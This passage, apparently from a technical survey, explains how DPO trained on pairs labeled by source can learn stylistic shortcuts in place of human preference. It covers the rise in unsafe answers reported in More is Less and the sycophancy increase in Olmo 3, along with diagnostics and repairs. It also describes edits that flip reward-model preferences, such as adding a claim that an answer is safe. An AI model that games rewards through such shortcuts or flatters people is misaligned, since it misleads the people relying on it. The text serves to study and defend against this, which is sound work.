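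More of this depends on chance when the rejected source is narrow. Suppose the chosen answers average 100 tokens with a standard deviation of 50. The rejected answers all come from one small model at a low temperature, and average 120 tokens with a standard deviation of 10. If both lengths follow a normal distribution and nothing else differs, the log density ratio is 0.4 for a 100-token answer and 28 for a 200-token one. The chosen source rarely writes 200 tokens, but the rejected source almost never does, so the ideal reward strongly favors an unusually long answer.

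In a dataset of 50,000 pairs, about 1,100 chosen answers and no rejected ones would be longer than 200 tokens, so the model would have no examples of bad long answers to learn from. The same applies to any fault that the source of rejected answers doesn't produce. If every rejected answer about cooking eggs gives the wrong time in a polite tone, the pairs contain no examples of rudeness to train against.

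Replacing some rejected answers with samples from the reference model is an easy way to make the rejected set more varied. Suppose the reference model's answers average 110 tokens with a standard deviation of 40, and the developer replaces a tenth of the rejected answers with samples from that model. The ideal reward for a 200-token answer then drops from 28 to 2.6, while the reward for a 100-token answer hardly changes. With β = 1, the mixture also keeps π_ref · p+/p− at or below ten times p+, so before rescaling, the formula can't give a large weight to a text that the chosen source almost never produces.

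The chosen responses also need breadth. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* advises developers who filter their data to keep enough high-quality responses and not to select only for clear preferences.

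## Detecting training that has stopped tracking human preference

During a DPO run on source-labeled pairs, the loss can fall, the margins widen and benchmark scores hold steady while the model gets worse at something people care about. The clearest measured case concerns safety. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) built preference pairs in seven ways from the same 10,000 prompts and trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each set. All six models had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples.

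With general prompts, the method had little effect on each model's average score on five benchmarks, which varied by at most two points across the seven sets. Some individual benchmark scores varied more. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 47% on MMLU after training on the original dataset and 37% when GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, but its TruthfulQA score was 11 points higher with the GPT-4o pairs.

The results were very different with safety prompts. Each trained model responded to 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4o rated how harmful the responses were. The table shows how many responses got the worst rating, averaged over the six models.

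| Chosen response | Rejected response | Who labels the pair | Worst-rated answers | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one people preferred in the original dataset | The model's own | Source | 57% | 31–69% |
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | Source | 54% | 30–66% |
| A larger model's | The model's own | Source | 55% | 33–69% |
| Best of six similar-sized models | Worst of the six | Reward model | 28% | 3–45% |
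| Best of eleven models | Worst of the eleven | Reward model | 22% | 4–39% |
| From the original dataset | From the original dataset | People | 26% | 4–41% |
| The model's own best | The model's own worst | Reward model | 14% | 1–29% |

Pairs drawn from the model itself gave the lowest rate for all six models, and a repeat with prompts from another safety dataset showed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to mixing sources, but the table suggests that the labels matter more. Letting a reward model pick the winner roughly halves the rate even when up to eleven models supply the responses, and drawing both responses from one model lowers it further. The comparison doesn't show whether the source-labeled pairs made the models less safe than before DPO or only failed to make them safer.

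The problem was not visible in the training loss, which dropped almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o's answers were the chosen responses. With the model's own ranked responses, the loss stayed fairly high and declined slowly. A linear classifier trained to tell chosen from rejected responses separated the GPT-4o pairs almost perfectly, but its scores for chosen and rejected responses overlapped in the self-generated pairs. Across all models and datasets, pairs that were moderately easy to separate produced the safest models. Very easy pairs did badly, and so did very hard ones, perhaps because their labels contained little information about safety.

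The researchers tested three possible explanations for what the models learned instead of safety, using a dataset with a 51% rate. The rate was 49% after matching the average lengths of the two responses, 60% after removing stray formatting, and 53% after keeping only pairs with equal relevance scores. With 100 test requests, differences of this size could be chance, but none of the three changes came close to solving the problem.

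The density ratio may explain this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-4o refuses 95% of harmful requests and the model being trained already refuses 70%. The density ratio is then about 8 times higher for refusals than for other responses. If some phrase also appears in 99% of GPT-4o's answers and 1% of the model's, the ratio is 9,801 times higher for answers with the phrase than for those without it. At the ideal optimum the model would learn both differences, but the phrase alone distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one in nearly every pair, so the gradient shrinks before the model learns much about refusing. Also, 70% of the rejected responses to these requests are themselves refusals, which DPO makes less likely.

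### Mixed sources that worked

The good results of delta learning and *Olmo 3* with large-over-small pairs are consistent with *More is Less*. The gains were mostly on general benchmarks, where Wang and colleagues also found no harm, and Blank and colleagues found that Olmo 3 became more sycophantic during DPO.

The source of the rejected responses may also matter. In all three failing datasets, they came from the model being trained, so DPO pushed it away from its own refusals. In the large-over-small recipes, another model wrote them. Self-play is therefore riskier, and a developer who uses it on safety prompts has particular reason to test whether the model still refuses.

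Source labels can improve safety when the responses differ in little else, as in RLCD, which generates them from nearly identical prompts. Whether the labels help in a given dataset therefore depends on how the two sources differ apart from quality.

### Training a source classifier

Before any DPO training, a developer can start to check whether the learned reward will track human preference by training a classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones, using equal numbers of each, and testing it on prompts it hasn't seen. By the NCE argument, the ideal classifier's log-odds are log(p+/p−), where p+ and p− are the probabilities of a response under the chosen and rejected distributions, so even a modest classifier gives a rough preview of the reward that DPO will learn.

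It will probably do well. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a text-embedding model to recognize which of five chat models had written a response. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Models from the same family were harder to tell apart, especially when they were close in size. The classifier separated Qwen2.5 7B from 72B with 83% accuracy, and 14B from 32B with 63%.

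A classifier could also reach high accuracy by recognizing wrong answers, so high accuracy isn't necessarily a fault, and it helps to compare it with human agreement. If people read 200 of the pairs and prefer the chosen response in 80% of them, a classifier that relied only on human preference would pick the chosen response 80% of the time. A trained classifier that reaches 99% must be using something else as well.

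The next step is to find out what the classifier relies on by hiding parts of the text. Sun and colleagues shuffled the words of each response and lost very little accuracy, so word choice alone is enough to identify most models. With only the first token of each response, the classifier was still right about half the time. A developer can train further classifiers on length and formatting alone, or on the opening words alone. If one of these does nearly as well as the classifier trained on the full text, DPO can fit the labels without learning about content, and the dataset needs work. If the restricted classifiers do poorly and the full-text classifier relies on errors such as wrong cooking times, the pairs are probably sound. If even the full-text classifier's accuracy is close to 50%, the two sources hardly differ and there is little to learn.

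For datasets pooled from several generators, it's worth running the test separately for each type of prompt. Curci and colleagues show that pooling weakens a shortcut only if the generators vary within each domain. If one pair of models wrote all the mathematics answers and another pair wrote all the programming answers, each domain still has its own perfectly consistent shortcut, even though the dataset as a whole looks varied.

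### Reading an early collapse of the loss

In the first epoch, the loss on each batch is measured on pairs the model hasn't trained on yet. If the loss collapses within a few steps, the model can't have done it by memorizing pairs, so it must have found a cue that works across prompts.

Human agreement gives a rough idea of how low the loss should go. Let a be the share of pairs in which people prefer the chosen response. Suppose the reward depends only on quality, and that people's preference is the best guess quality allows about which response is the chosen one. The loss on new pairs then can't average less than

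2(1 − a) log 2.

The loss achievable from quality alone is lowest when quality settles some pairs completely and leaves the rest to chance. With a = 0.8, 40% of the pairs are left to chance and each contributes log 2, so the average loss is 0.28. A first-epoch loss of 0.02 on such data shows that the model has learned to recognize the source by something other than quality.

A loss that stays high doesn't show that training is still tracking human preference, because a small β or a low learning rate can keep it high for a long time even on data full of shortcuts. The test is also uninformative when every rejected response is a verified error, because then a = 1, the floor is zero, and the loss can collapse as the model learns to avoid errors.

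### Testing on human-judged pairs from one source

The most direct check is whether the implicit reward agrees with people on pairs in which both responses come from the same model. Held-out pairs from the training data are not a good test, because recognizing the source of each response is enough to get them right. Two samples from one model don't offer that clue. When Sun and colleagues tried to distinguish responses that one model had produced with different sampling methods, accuracy was between 50 and 60%.

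The model being trained is the best source for these pairs, since its own responses are the ones that further training will make more or less likely. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues more generally that a reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark can be misleading if the benchmark's responses differ substantially from the current model's. The procedure is to sample two responses to each of several hundred prompts, have people choose between them without knowing the scores, and count how often the score, β log(π_θ/π_ref), is higher for the response they chose. With 400 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points.

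A result near 50%, together with high accuracy on held-out training pairs, means the reward distinguishes responses by their source and little else. A result clearly below 50% is worse, because further training will tend to favor the responses people like less. A result between 60% and 70% is normal for an implicit reward, even one trained on quality labels.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared implicit rewards with explicit ones, which a separate output layer computes from the model's internal state at the end of a response. Both kinds of reward model started from the same six language models and were trained on the same pairs with the same loss. In the table, "reworded" means paraphrases and translations for the chat data, and a second set of mathematics problems for the mathematics data.

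| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | Same type | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | Reworded | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Same type | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| | Reworded | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

An earlier comparison had found a smaller gap. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit and implicit reward models on three preference datasets. On test pairs similar to the training data, each won about half the time. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit reward won over 90% of the comparisons, with an average lead of 3 points and a largest lead of 7. In the newer results, however, the implicit reward did better on mathematics and code after training on chat.

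Razin and colleagues trace the weakness to how an implicit reward is computed from token probabilities. Suppose the model begins its egg answer with "Six" 40% of the time, "About" 30% and a third word 30%. One gradient step that raises the log-probability of "Six" by 0.54 lowers that of "About" by 0.36, because the probabilities must sum to one. The reward for "About six minutes" can therefore fall while the reward for "Six minutes" rises, although the two answers mean the same thing. An explicit reward doesn't have this trade-off between words, and if the model represents the two answers similarly, both rewards rise.

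In a small experiment, the researchers wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained models to prefer agreement. Both the explicit and implicit rewards were perfectly accurate on these eight responses. On paraphrases of them, the explicit reward was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time, meaning it almost always preferred disagreement.

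Poor accuracy on same-source pairs has two possible causes, which a developer can tell apart by training an explicit reward model on the same dataset. If that model also fails, the labels reflect something other than human preference. If only the implicit reward fails, the labels contain useful information that DPO isn't learning well, and the developer might use the explicit model to rank fresh responses. Lin and colleagues tried this with Gemma-2B. After DPO, the model won 10.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons. Two more rounds of training on new pairs ranked by its own implicit reward raised this to 11.1%, while two rounds with pairs ranked by an explicit reward raised it to 13.9%.

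When human judgments are scarce, a developer can use them on the most informative comparisons. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) searches a large pool of responses for the pairs on which two reward models disagree most, and sends only those to a trusted judge. The two models could be the implicit reward and any reward model trained on human choices. The result shows which of the two to trust where they differ, but it doesn't measure overall accuracy.

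*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark tested on 24 reward-model configurations, uses two other measures worth copying. One is whether the reward ranks the best of four responses first, which random guessing does 25% of the time. The other is whether the ranking stays the same when the prompt is paraphrased.

### Changing the style and keeping the content

Same-source pairs can miss a shortcut that is rare in the test responses, so such a shortcut needs a separate test. In the earlier example of ornate and plain answers, the learned reward gave ornateness twice the weight of correctness, but only 10% of the rejected source's answers were ornate. Among pairs of one correct and one wrong answer from that source, only 9% would match a plain correct answer with an ornate wrong one, so this badly distorted reward would still score 91%.

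A developer can create the missing combinations by having a language model rewrite a response in the other source's style without changing what it says, then measuring how much the implicit reward changes. A change that is small compared with the typical reward gap between a good and a bad answer is reassuring. If rewriting a wrong answer in the chosen source's style raises its reward above that of a correct answer, the model has learned to use style as a shortcut.

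A rewrite also brings in the habits of the model that made it, so comparing it with the original mixes the effect of those habits with the effect of the intended change. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing two rewrites. Each response was lengthened, and the lengthened version was then shortened, with the content kept the same. A reward model that ignored length would prefer each version about half the time, but an ordinary reward model's choices split roughly 25 to 75. The same model was also no better than chance at telling a long answer that stayed on topic from one that drifted off it.

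Simple edits can have large effects on explicit reward models too. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) tested a reward model that had 81% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. Its accuracy was 60% on reWordBench, which applies changes such as paraphrases and irrelevant added text.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searches for edits that reverse a reward model's preference. One method finds the words that affect the reward most and has GPT-4o replace them with synonyms until the ranking flips. Another adds a sentence to the worse answer stating that it is helpful and safe, and adds a warning to the better one. Such searches reveal weaknesses but don't measure how often they matter, so random rewrites give a better estimate of everyday reliability.

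### Comparing human win rate with the implicit reward

The remaining check follows the model during training. It's tempting to plot the average implicit reward of the model's own responses and treat a rising curve as progress. But this average is

E[β log(π_θ/π_ref)] = β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

with responses drawn from π_θ. It starts at zero and can never be negative, so it rises when the model moves away from the reference in any direction, good or bad.

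This curve lacks human judgments, which the developer can add by measuring the human win rate against the reference model. At several checkpoints, the developer samples one response from the current model and one from the reference model for each of a few hundred prompts, then asks people which they prefer. If the win rate rises with the KL divergence, people like how the model is changing. If the win rate levels off while the divergence keeps growing, further training only adds risk. If it falls, the developer should return to an earlier checkpoint. A plot of win rate against KL divergence also works for runs with different values of β, provided that the divergence is not multiplied by β.

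In the ideal case, the covariance argument given earlier implies that when the win rate falls, the model's current responses with higher learned reward tend to be worse. The learned reward's accuracy on human-judged pairs sampled from the same checkpoint should then be below 50%, so each test can confirm the other.

The main evidence for this pattern in DPO is the rise and fall in win rates that Barla and colleagues found, but their pairs were labeled by quality. Nobody in the work covered here has tracked human win rates across checkpoints or values of β for pairs labeled by source.

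Accuracy on pairs can't replace the win rate, because a model can rank responses well without being able to write good ones. Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer valid Hamiltonian cycles (round trips that visit every point in a network exactly once) to invalid ones. The implicit reward was correct on 99.3% of new cases, but the models generated no valid cycles.

In *More is Less*, the general benchmarks didn't reveal the safety problem, so developers need to measure the win rate separately on prompts that test each behavior they must preserve. The choice of safety measure also matters. For Mistral-7B-v0.1 trained on human-labeled pairs, a simple keyword count put the rate of unsafe answers at 90%, while GPT-4o gave only 4% of the answers its worst rating.

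### Drawing both responses from one model

The most effective fix in *More is Less* was to sample several responses from the model and use a reward model to select the best and worst, instead of labeling responses by their source. This lowered the average rate of unsafe answers to 14% without reducing performance on general benchmarks.

The result depends on the judge, whose errors and shortcuts now enter the labels. The model also learns only from responses it can already write. A developer who wants the model to gain new abilities from a stronger source could compromise by using source labels on prompts for those abilities and ranked same-model pairs for safety, though Wang and colleagues didn't test this mixture.

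### Rewriting and pooling

Matching the style of the two sources makes it only slightly harder to tell them apart. When Sun and colleagues told four models to answer in one short paragraph or without any formatting, the classifier's accuracy fell from 96% to 93% and 91%, respectively. It stayed above 90% when another model rephrased or translated the responses. The models evidently differ partly in the content of their responses, which a faithful rewrite preserves.

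Rewriting can still remove a particular shortcut, such as a stock opening phrase, and some of the remaining differences may concern quality. The developer should use the same model to rewrite both responses, so that its habits don't distinguish one from the other, and then retrain the source classifier. If another irrelevant cue has replaced the old one, more rewriting is unlikely to help.

Pooling generators works only to the extent that each one supplies both chosen and rejected responses. Even then, Curci and colleagues note that if the judge assigning the labels favors a certain style, a larger pool won't obviously remove that bias.

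### Adding pairs that isolate quality

Another approach adds new pairs to the dataset to weaken the link between style and label. Srivastava and colleagues' method, Crome, trains explicit reward models with two kinds of added pairs. For a *causal* pair, a language model changes one quality of an answer, such as its accuracy, and leaves the rest as it was as far as possible. The better version is the chosen response. For a *neutral* pair, the method takes two existing answers, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them as tied. The loss for a tie is

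−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

where Δ is the difference between the two rewards, and it is lowest when Δ = 0.

If a question is about tax, an answer about boiling eggs and one about frying them are equally useless. A reward that still scores the longer or better formatted answer higher has learned a shortcut. Developers can detect this without knowing in advance what the shortcut is.

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for Bradley-Terry reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier augmentation method that also uses ties.

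| Training data | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 79.1 | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| With RRM's added pairs | 83.5 | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 |
| With Crome's added pairs | 85.5 | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 |

Most of Crome's advantage over RRM is in safety, and it does worse than RRM on hard chat. When Crome and an ordinary reward model each chose the best of 32 responses, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 45% of cases and the ordinary model's in 22%, with the rest tied.

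Srivastava and colleagues also tried other neutral pairs. In one version, a language model rewrites the worse answer to match the better one's content but keeps the original style. This version gave the best results on reWordBench, while the unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. All the versions with neutral pairs were more robust than causal pairs alone.

None of this work tested DPO. In theory, the tie loss works just as well with implicit rewards, but ties attached to unrelated questions leave the density ratio for the original prompts unchanged. A model that could fit any ratio would therefore learn exactly the same reward for those prompts as before. These ties can help only through generalization, by making it harder for the network to use one rule about style everywhere. Since implicit rewards generalize poorly to new wordings, Crome's gains may shrink with DPO.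 Causal pairs look safer because they add contrasts in quality to the original prompts.

### Newer methods from 2026 and targeted repairs

Lu and colleagues' method, CARP, rewards answers that show what the question was. They train a small decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response, and add the reconstruction error to the reward model's loss. Flattery and padding fit almost any prompt, so they don't help the decoder. With this added term, a Gemma-2-9B reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%, and it came to choose between longer and shorter rewrites almost evenly, at 48 to 52.

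The decoder measures only relevance. It scored original responses above padded or flattering rewrites 88% of the time, but its scores didn't distinguish chosen from rejected responses at all, so a relevant wrong answer scores well. On safety, CARP did slightly worse than ordinary training (88.2% against 89.7%), because a good reply to a harmful request departs from what the user asked for.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* finds internal features that react abnormally to meaningless edits and suppresses them, which corrects the reward model's scores without retraining. It reports substantially fewer wrong preferences on tests of harmlessness and hallucination. For DPO, this could correct a reward model that ranks candidate responses, but it wouldn't repair a language model already trained on bad pairs.

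*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, a method that uses a reward model to find its own mistakes. REFORM takes a language model that writes good responses and steers it, word by word, towards ones that the reward model scores low. A similar search with a language model that writes bad responses finds ones that score high. Pathmanathan and Huang ran both searches on only the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, and added the misscored responses to the training data with corrected labels.

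This made the dataset 10% larger, compared with 700% for RRM. The retrained reward models held up better on average when the researchers padded responses, repeated phrases or misspelled words, but slightly worse when the researchers capitalized words. Accuracy on unchanged pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, but both drops are within the margin of error for 512 test pairs. Starting with the lowest-loss pairs suits source-labeled data because a shortcut separates those pairs most easily.

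### Adding some human-judged pairs

Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people label the mistakes that their search finds, but didn't try it. The closest evidence for mixing labels comes from *Olmo 3*, where combining pairs judged by a language model with unjudged pairs worked better than using either kind alone.

Even a small share of human labels could matter, because a few contrary labels reduce a false reward more when it is larger. Suppose two answers to the same prompt differ only in a stock phrase that people don't care about, and the source labels favor the answer with the phrase 99% of the time, which is odds of 99 to 1. If people instead judge a tenth of these pairs and choose each answer half the time, the answer with the phrase wins 94% of all the pairs, and the odds fall to 16 to 1. If people judge 30% of the pairs, the odds fall to about 5 to 1.

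However, the judged pairs must contain the contrast that needs correcting. If both answers include the phrase, or neither does, a human label provides no information about it. So the same-source pairs that work well as a test may be a poor choice for this repair. It is better to give annotators pairs in which the source classifier's strongest cue favors one answer and quality seems to favor the other, such as a plain answer with the right cooking time and a polished one with the wrong time. Pairs used for training this way can no longer serve as a test, so the developer needs to set some human judgments aside from the start.
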